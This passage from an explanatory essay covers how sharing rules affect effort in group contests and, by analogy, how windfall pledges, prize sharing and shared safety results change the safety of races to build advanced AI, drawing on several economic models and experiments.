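| 100% | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 | 29% |

The dominant member takes more of the winnings but still has fewer offspring than his partner, because his effort reduces his reproduction by more than his larger share increases it. Like an altruist, he does worse than his partner, but he would do even worse if he made less effort, because he is in effect competing with the dominant members of other groups.

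Moderate inequality leaves the group's total effort unchanged. The total rises only after the lowest ranks stop contributing, because the others then more than make up for them. In larger groups, the lowest ranks stop at a lower level of inequality. In a group of eight with q equal to 1, for example, everyone contributes only if the smallest share is above 11.4 percent, compared with an equal share of 12.5 percent.

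Gavrilets and Fortunato checked these results by simulating 1,000 groups for 200,000 generations. Sons stayed in the group where they were born, so the men in a group were somewhat related. In groups of eight where the top man took about 31 percent of the winnings, only the three highest ranks contributed much. Relatedness raised effort slightly but did not change the pattern.

They conclude that hierarchical groups would probably outcompete egalitarian ones, which is nearly the reverse of Bowles's argument. Their model does not test this directly, because all the groups in a given population divide their winnings in the same way and egalitarian groups never compete with hierarchical ones.

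The result also depends on a few people being able to do the work of many. Gavrilets and Fortunato note that if time or physical strength limits what one person can do, more members will contribute than their theory predicts. A chief may be able to do most of the planning for a raid, but not most of the fighting. They also leave out norms and punishment, which can keep an egalitarian group fighting hard. One of their own examples is the pirate crews of the early eighteenth century, which were effective raiders although a captain's share of the booty was only twice an ordinary sailor's.

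Some evidence fits their prediction about who makes the effort. High-ranking male chimpanzees travel farther into border areas on patrol than other males do. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, the most aggressive warriors had fewer surviving children than other men. Gavrilets and Fortunato also cite the U.S. Army in Iraq, where lieutenants had the highest death rate. This example is weaker, since leading patrols is a lieutenant's job and lieutenants do not take most of the spoils.

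### Dividing the spoils by effort

A group can also reward effort directly. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, studied groups that compete for a fixed prize and whose members each choose how much effort to contribute. In models of this kind, a group's chance of winning is usually its share of the total effort. The winning group divides a fraction α of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort. So α is a leveling rate for the prize, with equal shares at α = 1 and shares proportional to effort at α = 0.

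Suppose two groups of five compete for a prize of 100 units, and each unit of effort costs the person who makes it one unit. If both groups share the prize equally among their members, the ten people make 10 units of effort in total. If both divide half of the prize in proportion to effort and the rest equally, they make 50, and if both divide all of it in proportion to effort, they make 90. As in the hunting example, people contribute less under equal sharing because four fifths of whatever a member wins for the group goes to others.

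This effort produces nothing, since it only determines who gets an existing prize. Nitzan was interested in free riding partly because it reduces this waste. The next table gives the outcomes for the same two groups.

| How each group divides the prize | Effort per member | Net gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 1 in each group | 9 in each group |
| Group A equally; Group B divides a quarter by effort | 0 in A, 4 in B | 0 in A, 16 in B |
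| Both entirely by effort | 9 in each group | 1 in each group |

In the second row, Group B's members make 20 units of effort between them, mostly to get larger shares than one another. No one in Group A gains by contributing against that much effort, so Group B always wins. A group can gain a lot by abandoning equal sharing while its rival keeps it. *Endogenous sharing rules in collective-group rent-seeking* models groups that choose their rules before the contest, and finds that two groups of equal size both end up dividing the prize by effort. Their total effort is then the same as if every member competed alone, and in the example everyone is worse off than if both groups had shared equally.

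This prediction assumes each group knows its rival's rule before deciding how much effort to make. *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* questions that assumption. A forager band could hardly know how a hostile band planned to divide its loot. People can also leave a group whose rule they dislike. *When an effort-maximizing team architecture is unstable* (2026) models contests in which members can break away to form new teams. In that model, equal sharing favors smaller teams, but the ranking reverses among teams that can withstand breakaways.

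### Group contests in the laboratory

Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reviews experiments in which people spend money or effort to win a prize for their group. Three sets of experiments compared dividing the prize equally with dividing it by effort, and in all three, people contributed more when their reward depended on their own contribution. In one of them, by Tamar Kugler and colleagues, a group of three competed against a group of five. Theory predicted that under equal division each member of the small group would contribute 7.8 units and each member of the large group 2.8, which would give the small group the advantage. Under division by effort, everyone was predicted to contribute 32.8. However, the large group won more often under both rules.

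People also contribute far more under equal sharing than self-interest predicts. When groups of four competed and the winners split the prize equally, contributions were up to five times the predicted level, and few people contributed nothing. When members could punish free riders, contributions were up to nine times the predicted level. In an earlier field experiment in an orange grove, pickers produced 35 percent more when a bonus went to the more productive of two groups. Their output tended to rise over time, but it tended to fall when there was no rival group.

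It is not clear why people contribute so much. Some may enjoy winning, and others may misjudge the odds. *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025) points out that effort can depend on feelings about one's own group and its rivals, as well as on strategy. According to Sheremeta, the evidence is mixed on whether people combine generosity toward their own group with hostility toward others. He also reports that people overspend in contests between individuals, where they have no groupmates to help, so altruism cannot explain all of the excess.

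The experiment closest to Gavrilets and Fortunato's argument is Ma and Trevisan's (2023) *An Experiment on Inequality within Groups in Contest*, which set equal groups against unequal ones. In Edinburgh, 168 people played 30 rounds in groups of two, with new partners in each round. In every contest, one group had two equally able members who split the prize evenly. In the other, the members differed in ability, in their share of the prize, or in both. More able members could make the same effort at a lower cost, and unequal prize shares were 75 and 25 percent.

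| How the unequal group differed | Predicted effort (equal group, unequal group) | Observed effort (equal group, unequal group) | Unequal group's average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 14.0, 17.1 | 37.3, 35.3 | 48.4% |
| Prize shares only | 14.0, 17.1 | 32.3, 35.8 | 51.5% |
| Larger share to the abler member | 13.2, 23.1 | 31.0, 42.2 | 57.8% |

Unequal shares alone gave groups a small advantage, mainly in later rounds, as contributions declined in equal groups but not in unequal ones. The advantage was much larger when the more able person received the larger share. Inequality in ability alone had no significant effect.

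The groups that differed only in prize shares made a little more effort than their equal rivals but earned slightly less, 770 points against 794, because effort cost points. Partners with a quarter of the prize contributed 10.3 units on average, although theory predicted they would contribute almost nothing. Those with three quarters contributed 25 and earned more than their partners, so they were not exploited, unlike the leaders in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model. One reason may be that losing groups in the model leave fewer descendants, so their leaders have more at stake than the prize. However, Sheremeta reports experiments in which stronger members sometimes earned less than weaker ones.

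Except where the groups differed only in ability, people responded to incentives about as much as theory predicted. With unequal prize shares, the predicted difference in effort between the groups was 3.1 units and the observed difference was 3.5. With unequal shares and abilities, the predicted difference was 9.9 and the observed difference was 11.2. But both groups made about 18 units more effort than predicted, however they divided the prize. Some of this excess probably came from mistakes and a taste for risk. Ma and Trevisan found that people who contributed more than their own beliefs justified tended to be risk-seeking, and that they overcontributed less as they gained experience.

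The theory behind the experiment also limits how far the result applies. Unequal shares raise a group's effort only if the cost of effort rises more slowly than the square of effort. If the cost rises with the square, the division of the prize makes no difference, and if it rises faster, equal shares produce more effort. The participants' cost rose only slightly faster than effort itself. Danger in battle may well rise much faster, because a man who fights twice as long may be far more than twice as likely to die.

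### Which contributions sharing discourages

In the models of Bowles and colleagues, altruists help and non-altruists don't, whatever the reward, so sharing cannot discourage anyone from helping. In the contest models, people contribute more when they expect to gain more, and equal sharing reduces that gain.

The two approaches also differ in who they assume bears the cost. With the costs and benefits of the earlier examples, a man who would have lost 1 unit of meat by guarding loses only about 0.3 if his camp of 20 pools two thirds of its food. If the camp pooled more than about 95 percent, even a selfish person would gain by helping, because his share of the benefit to the camp would exceed what he gave up. So pooling, which discourages hunting, also reduces what a man loses by guarding.

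Shared meat cannot make up for a wound, however, and in the contest models members bear all their own costs because the group shares only the winnings. Leveling is therefore most likely to support contributions of food, or of time people would otherwise spend getting it, and most likely to discourage dangerous work done for a share of the spoils. A band could avoid much of the problem by pooling meat while giving raiders more of the loot.

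Some evidence suggests that the effect of inequality on cooperation depends on the kind of inequality. *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* reports that differences in the resources individuals can contribute typically reduce cooperation in experiments, but differences in social influence can increase it, for instance by helping a group coordinate. It also reports that primate species that share the rewards of joint work more evenly seem more likely to cooperate.

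The timing of changes in behavior could help show which account fits a real group. If a camp raised its levy from one third to two thirds, a self-interested hunter's reward for an extra unit would fall from 68 to 37 percent of its value, so he should hunt less within weeks. If people were fixed types, help in the camp would hardly change at first, and altruists would decline more slowly over later generations than they had before. Records of how the same people behave before and after moving to a camp with a different rule would be especially useful. The Hadza honey games come close, but the players may have been copying their campmates or following a local norm rather than responding to reward.

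To measure how people respond to reward, researchers would have to vary the sharing rule among people who know each other and expect to go on living together, and record dangerous work separately from work that requires giving up only food. The laboratory contests vary the rule, but mostly among strangers who play for an hour or so. For warfare, the most useful records would show who joined each raid and what they expected to get from it. *Intergroup conflict* cites fieldwork by Sarah Mathew among the Turkana, who promise reluctant members of the community an attractive share of the spoils. These promises suggest that some Turkana men would not fight without a reward, but the men who join without such promises may be closer to the altruists in Bowles's models.

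## Sharing AI windfalls

The Turkana promise spoils to reluctant men because people try harder for a larger reward. In a race to build advanced AI, trying harder can mean skipping safety work to finish sooner. A smaller reward for the winner might therefore make the race safer. The Windfall Clause is the best-known proposal that would reduce the winner's reward, although its designers had a different purpose in mind.

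### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies bind themselves to give away part of any windfall. It suggests defining a windfall as profits of about 1 percent or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It offers illustrative brackets, like those of an income tax, as a starting point.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
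|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2 percent of world product would give away about a tenth of those profits. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 percent bracket. The small payments in the second bracket are meant to get companies used to paying and to make it harder for them to argue later that they never intended to be bound.

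Because the brackets apply to each company separately, the clause raises much less if several companies share the market. One company with profits of 4.5 percent of world product would owe about 0.7 percent of world product. Five companies with profits of 0.9 percent each would owe 0.04 percent in total.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe three possible recipients. A fund run by experts could make grants to whatever projects improve welfare most per dollar. A trust could divide the money equally among everyone alive, so that $488 billion would give each of ten billion people about $49 a year. Or a group of specialized teams could use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

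The windfall clause is meant to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, limit inequality, and keep societies stable during rapid change. Companies that sign would gain goodwill, recruit researchers more easily, and face less risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. O'Keefe and colleagues do not list a safer AI race among these benefits. They discuss competition mainly as a risk to companies that sign, since investors may prefer competitors that have promised nothing. They also write that they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause, all things considered.

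### Why the timing matters legally

Company directors have to act in the interests of the company, so a shareholder might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business judgment, but they expect gifts to charity to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they look to the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. Payments under the clause could be well above that.

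O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a company's promise to share AI windfalls by its expected cost on the day of signing. They suppose that a company has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that promise would have cost about $649 million in 2019, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare it to stock options, which cost a company little to grant and may later be worth billions. A shareholder would have about three years from the signing to object.

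This argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If a company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same amount starting ten years after signing, the same calculation would give an expected cost of about $170 billion. Directors would find that much harder to justify as good public relations. O'Keefe and colleagues also say the clause will be harder to sell once a company can see a windfall coming.

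### A race in which safety costs speed

The argument that sharing could make a race safer starts from an older model. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

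A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, so overtaking is worthwhile only if es is greater than Δ. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

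With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of a disaster is 75 percent. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to win. That would give it an expected payoff of 0.05, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.25), so it has no reason to cut that far. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.1 from losing.

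Armstrong and his coauthors find that more teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 38 percent risk of disaster if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 59 percent if both teams know both. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest ways to lower enmity, such as building trust, merging projects and sharing discoveries.

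### Pledging part of the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this race that the winner will give a share τ of its prize to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than money they keep, and the model calls the degree to which they do so donation enmity, here written d. A firm with d = 0 values donating the prize as much as keeping it, while a firm with d = 1 considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

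In the earlier race with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, suppose that the firms pledge half of the prize and that d is 0.2. If the winner succeeds, the donated half is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each firm. The half the winner keeps is worth 0.5 to the winner and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the loser. A success is therefore worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, so the pledge reduces the gap between winning and losing from 0.8 to 0.4.

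In general, the pledge reduces the gap from e to (1 − τ)e. Both firms value the donated part equally, whoever wins, so it cancels. A levy leaves a gap of (1 − t)c for the same reason.

The winner's safety becomes:

s = Δ(1 − τd) / ((1 − τ)e)

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.4, or 0.45. Dividing the lead by the smaller gap alone would give 0.5. The result is lower because a disaster now destroys a prize worth only 0.9 to the winner, so firms have slightly less reason to avoid a disaster.

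| Share pledged (τ) | Gap between winning and losing | Winner's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 79% | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from large pledges. Under the brackets proposed in 2020, a company whose profit equaled 2 percent of world product would give away only about 10 percent of that profit, which would raise the winner's safety in this race from 0.25 to 0.27. If its profit equaled 10 percent of world product, it would give away 18 percent, and its safety would be 0.29. The brackets can therefore raise a great deal of money for the public without making a race much safer.

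A pledge also differs from a forager's levy because donated profits leave the firms that competed for them, while pooled meat stays in the camp. In the model, the pledge raises the winner's safety because firms still place some value on the donations. If they valued a donation no more than a disaster, the winner's safety would stay at 0.25 for any pledge short of the whole prize.

### When firms gain by signing

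In the table, both firms do better with any pledge than with none, because each is more likely to survive and benefit. Bova and colleagues ask how general this is. In their main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2 sign before they know who is ahead. Both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as d is at most about 0.4, meaning they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more.

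More dangerous races make signing the pledge more attractive. With five firms instead of two, the limit on d rises to about 0.67 by the same formula. A firm would then sign even if it liked the good causes less than it liked its rivals, because without the pledge it would expect a disaster nearly half the time.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave a clause after learning who is ahead, but their own analysis gives a reason to doubt this. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can already be fully safe without a pledge, so a pledge costs it money and gives it nothing. Leads are this large in about 56 percent of races in the main example. If such a leader withdrew, the public would lose the money but no safety, and a firm with a huge lead is the most likely to earn a windfall.

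The model assumes that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This removes the temptation to stay out while others sign, because a firm that stays out cancels the pledge for everyone. It also lets a single firm, or a government that builds AI without signing, block the pledge.

Yet a pledge by the leader alone would produce most of the safety gain in this race. The second team has to be persuaded not to overtake, and that depends on how bad losing would be for it. If only the leader pledges half, losing is worth 0.5 to the second team, as before, and the leader's safety rises to 0.40 instead of 0.45. If only the second team pledges half, the leader's safety barely changes, at 0.26. Bova and colleagues do not report these cases, but the results follow from their payoffs.

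The leader would even gain by pledging alone, provided that it kept its lead. But investors might move their money to a rival. If that shrank the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety would fall to 0.20, which is lower than with no pledge. To address this problem, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could pay in shares. New investors could then buy a class of stock with a prior claim on windfall profits, so the pledge would not reduce their return. That would protect the leader's funding but leave the new investors as keen to win as before.

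### Paying the rival instead of the public

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies when developers release a system, not how much safety work they do at a given moment. Two players, such as the United States and China, are each able to release an advanced AI, whose economic value V grows over time. Waiting allows more safety research, so the probability π that the AI is safe also grows. Releasing it costs I. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, whoever released it. If it is safe, the second mover gets a share S of the value and the first mover gets the rest. The expected payoffs are:

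first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player goes first once that is better than coming second. The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same either way, so the first release comes when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything. A player releases the AI as soon as its value, V, reaches 12.5, although each player then expects to lose 20. If the disaster were twice as bad, the release would still happen at 12.5, and each would expect to lose 40. The release is worth its risks for the two players together only once V reaches 62.5.

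| Second mover's share (S) | Value at which someone releases the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 50% | Never |

A 40 percent share delays the release until it no longer leaves the two players worse off on average. With equal shares, neither player wants to release first, because whoever does pays the cost of release and gets no more than the other. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because the benefits lost by waiting are finite, while the harm from a catastrophe may be infinite. That is a strong assumption if the AI would have saved many lives in the meantime.

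The factor 1 − 2S is the same as the levy factor 1 − t. If two players pool a fraction t of the prize and split it equally, the loser gets t/2, so S = t/2 and 1 − 2S = 1 − t.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

The claim that the size of the disaster makes no difference depends on how the race works. Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first at the same moment and with the same risk, so holding back makes no one safer. In the race between capability and safety, a team can overtake only by accepting more danger than its rival does, so the size of the disaster matters to it.

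The effect works through e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Suppose that a team values winning at 100, a rival's success at 20 and a disaster at 0, so that e is 0.8. If the value of a disaster falls to −100, the difference between winning and losing to a rival is still 80, but the difference between winning and a disaster grows from 100 to 200, and e falls to 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety then doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. In this case, frightening the teams raises safety as much as a pledge of half the prize to causes they value as much as themselves.

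Fear can also restrain developers in other models. Tan mentions one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which two players can settle on safe development if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his players are already racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms earn profits over time until a disaster ends the profits of both. The leading firm races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The leader has future profits to lose, and pausing does not hand the whole prize to its rival.

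Sharing the prize is therefore most valuable where Tan's assumptions hold, because fear does not slow developers down under those assumptions. If developers can see each other and pause, they may show some of the same restraint without sharing the prize.

### What each payment levels

Tan presents the Windfall Clause as a way to guarantee the second mover a payoff, but the 2020 proposal would pay the public or charities. The two arrangements have different effects. Suppose the winner of a race earns 100.

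| Arrangement | Winner keeps | Rival gets | Public gets | Gap between the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Half to the public | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A quarter to the rival | 75 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Half to the rival | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Giving half of a windfall to the public narrows the gap between the firms as much as giving a quarter to the rival. In Tan's formula, if the players care only about their own money, either payment would delay the release until the AI is worth 25. Only the payment to the public reduces the inequality between AI companies and everyone else, as O'Keefe and colleagues wanted. Paying the rival leaves the two firms' combined wealth unchanged.

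Payments to rivals can work even if firms do not care about charity, because a loser that receives 25 has a reason to want the winner to succeed safely. But an agreement among competitors to divide their profits looks like a cartel, and a joint promise to give money away is easier to defend.

Either payment could also weaken the incentive to do useful work, as equal division of the spoils did in the contest experiments. The race model cannot show this effect because each team's capability is fixed and teams choose only how careful to be. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause takes money only from profits so unlikely that they hardly affect a company's plans today. This is a good defense of the clause as a source of public money, but a clause that hardly affects companies' plans also won't make them more careful.

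### A winner too strong to pay

A company that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it could defeat lawsuits, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest giving the recipients a stake in the company, making the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that might help the company in court. Forager bands can act together against a bully, but if one company had an AI far better than anyone else's, its creditors might be too weak to make it pay even if they acted together.

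Doubts about payment matter before the race ends, because a pledge makes the race safer only if rivals believe it. If both firms think there is a 50% chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of half the prize has the same effect as a guaranteed quarter, and the winner's safety in the earlier example falls from 0.45 to 0.32.

Tan proposes a safeguard for a different promise, that a developer will accept liability for releasing an unsafe system. The developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before the release and forfeit it by releasing the system without a safety certificate. To make the developer wait as long as is best for both players together, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global. A smaller deposit would still cause some delay. A company cannot deposit windfall profits before it earns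 them, but it can hand over shares in advance, which is one reason to prefer shares to a promise of cash.

### Goals that money does not reach

Some developers race because they think a rival would be careless. Tan calls the resulting incentive the saviour premium and calculates it as D times the player's estimate of its own chance of a safe release minus its rival's. In the example above, suppose a player puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. The premium is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which covers the cost of release, so the player will release first even if the AI is worth almost nothing.

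Sharing the prize does not help much here. Even with equal shares, a player that believes its own system is safer would rather go first, because it expects the same half of the prize with a better chance of avoiding disaster. Its rival may believe the same about its own system. A promise of money could not change these beliefs, though evidence about whose system is safer could.

Governments and founders may also want control of the technology more than its profits. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize, which may be money, market share or economic power, is divisible. If half of the prize's value to the winner is control that the winner will not give up, pledging half of the money again shares only a quarter of the prize. Pledging all of the money would raise the winner's safety only to 0.45. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the benefits of advanced AI but leaves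 control in private hands.

### Commitments and public funds

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once made a similar commitment. Its first outside investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors would have kept nothing above this cap, so it would have left little reason to race for profits beyond it.

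OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to the company, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, and it will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The public's claim is now larger at moderate profits and probably smaller at extreme ones. The reorganization binds only OpenAI, but if every leading developer had given a charity a stake of about 26 percent, the race in the earlier example would be slightly safer, with the winner's safety at 0.32.

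The Windfall Clause remains a proposal, and Tan discusses it as one in the May 2026 draft of his paper. The more recent debate is about speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. A slower pace would leave more time to agree on how to share the windfall, but it would not change what the winner gets.

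Governments could also take a share through public wealth funds, which invest on behalf of citizens. Norway's, built on oil revenue, was already worth more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan an American fund, though not one specifically for AI. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version that would spread control as well as money. A public body would buy shares in AI companies, pay the dividends to everyone and give everyone votes they could not sell.

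Buying shares at the market price would not level the gains between developers, since the other shareholders would still gain far more if their own company won. Requiring every developer to hand over the same percentage of its shares would work like a pledge that companies could not opt out of. Governments that seized shares would have to compensate the owners, at least in the United States. Buying them would be extremely expensive, and companies could use takeover defenses that typically stop a buyer at 10 to 15 percent. A single fund with large stakes in several competing AI companies might also draw antitrust scrutiny.

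## Sharing safety results among AI developers

AI developers can share what they learn about safety at any time, but they can share a windfall only after one of them has earned it. A company can also explain a safety method to a competitor and still use it, which isn't true of profits it gives away.

Several kinds of safety results are worth sharing. Methods are ways to train or monitor a model so that it does less harm. Evaluation results show what a model can do and how it behaves in tests, such as whether it helps with a simulated cyberattack. Incident reports describe what went wrong in training or use. Threat information covers outside attacks, such as attempts to steal a model or to jailbreak it with prompts that get it to ignore its safeguards.

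### Lowering the cost of safety

As the two-group example showed, halving the cost c of helping reduces the altruist's loss, (1 − t)c, by as much as pooling half of all payoffs. Sharing a safety method is like lowering c, and a windfall pledge is like pooling payoffs.

The race model has a similar equivalence. It depends on μ, the highest capability a team can have. Bova and colleagues explain that μ measures how hard it is to develop the AI relative to how hard it is to make it fully safe. If shared methods cut the speed that full safety costs by a third, μ therefore rises by half. When μ is less than the enmity e, and n teams know one another's capabilities, the average risk of disaster is:

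1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

With two teams and an enmity (e) of 0.8, raising μ from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 83 to 75 percent. Cutting enmity by a third would have the same effect, because the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e. Halving the original risk to 42 percent would require a μ of 1.6, which means safety precautions would have to slow a team down only a quarter as much.

Reducing how much safety slows firms down doesn't make the outcome more equal, though. In the earlier race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, halving the slowdown from a given level of safety raises the winner's safety from 0.25 to 0.50. A pledge of half the prize to causes that both firms value as much as their own profits raises it by the same amount. But the loser's expected payoff is 0.10 with the smaller slowdown and 0.30 with the pledge, because without the pledge the winner still keeps the whole prize.

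It also matters which firm has the method. The next table uses the same race and a method that halves the speed lost to safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team loses the same amount of speed to safety, but their payoffs can also be used when the losses differ.

| Who has the method | Winner's safety | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Only the leader | 0.67 | 0.13 |
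| Only the rival | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When only the leader has the method, it can be careful without losing much speed, while the rival would still have to take great risks to overtake it. If the leader shares the method, overtaking becomes less dangerous for the rival, so the leader has to be less careful to stay ahead. Both firms end up worse off than if the leader had kept the method to itself. If the rival discovers the method first, giving it to the leader more than doubles the rival's expected payoff.

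This argument for secrecy depends on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the losing firm's system could also cause a disaster, the leader would have a reason to make its rival's system safer too.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Sharing evaluation results also lets competitors learn how capable a firm's models are. The earlier risks of 38 and 59 percent are for two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and a μ of 1. The next table, calculated with the same formulas from Armstrong and colleagues, adds other values of μ and the case in which each team knows only its own capability.

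| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about either team's capability, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take risks. Compared with teams knowing only their own capability, knowing both makes the race slightly safer in the first two rows and more dangerous in the third. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the winner can be reckless whenever the two are close. As μ grows, the probability that both teams are weak falls much faster than the probability that they are close.

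*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. The team with the higher score (capability minus safety) is more likely to win, but not certain to. A team that learns it is slightly behind then gains less by cutting safety, since a small improvement in its score barely changes its chances. In the paper's example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if a lead of 0.1 in the final score gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. If the chance is lower, sharing the information makes the race safer.

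They expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. This favors openness about capabilities early on and caution when companies are close to a decisive result.

These models assume that a firm far behind will stop competing, but people may not behave that way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's unsafe choice could lead to another's. If companies behave like these participants, a company that learns it has fallen behind may become less careful.

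Sharing methods for making models safer reveals less about which company is ahead, so it carries less of this risk. Companies also publish many test scores when they release a model, so sharing scores privately would mainly reveal new information about unreleased models.

### Spending the improvement on speed

In the race model, the leader gives up the same amount of speed for safety until it is fully safe, however much speed each unit of safety takes. If each unit takes half as much speed, the leader gets twice as much safety. Once it is fully safe, it uses any further reduction to go faster. A real company might use some of the reduction to go faster from the start.

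Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems (make them act as people intend) and tell every company, but some years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this possibility.

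The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Suppose a system with a performance of 10 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a new method cuts that chance to 10 percent. If the method also lets a company reach a performance of 12 at the old 20 percent risk, the company may choose the higher performance, especially if it expects its competitors to do the same. All of them could then have better systems that are as dangerous as the old ones.

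Companies are less likely to trade a safety gain for speed if they are already close to the highest performance they can reach. The new method cannot make them much faster, so they become safer. According to Modeling Cooperation, these companies cared least about safety to begin with. More careful companies have held back some performance and can use a small improvement to catch up, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety method also raises the highest performance anyone can reach, which would lead companies to give up some of the safety gain.

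Companies can even face more risk than before the discovery, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

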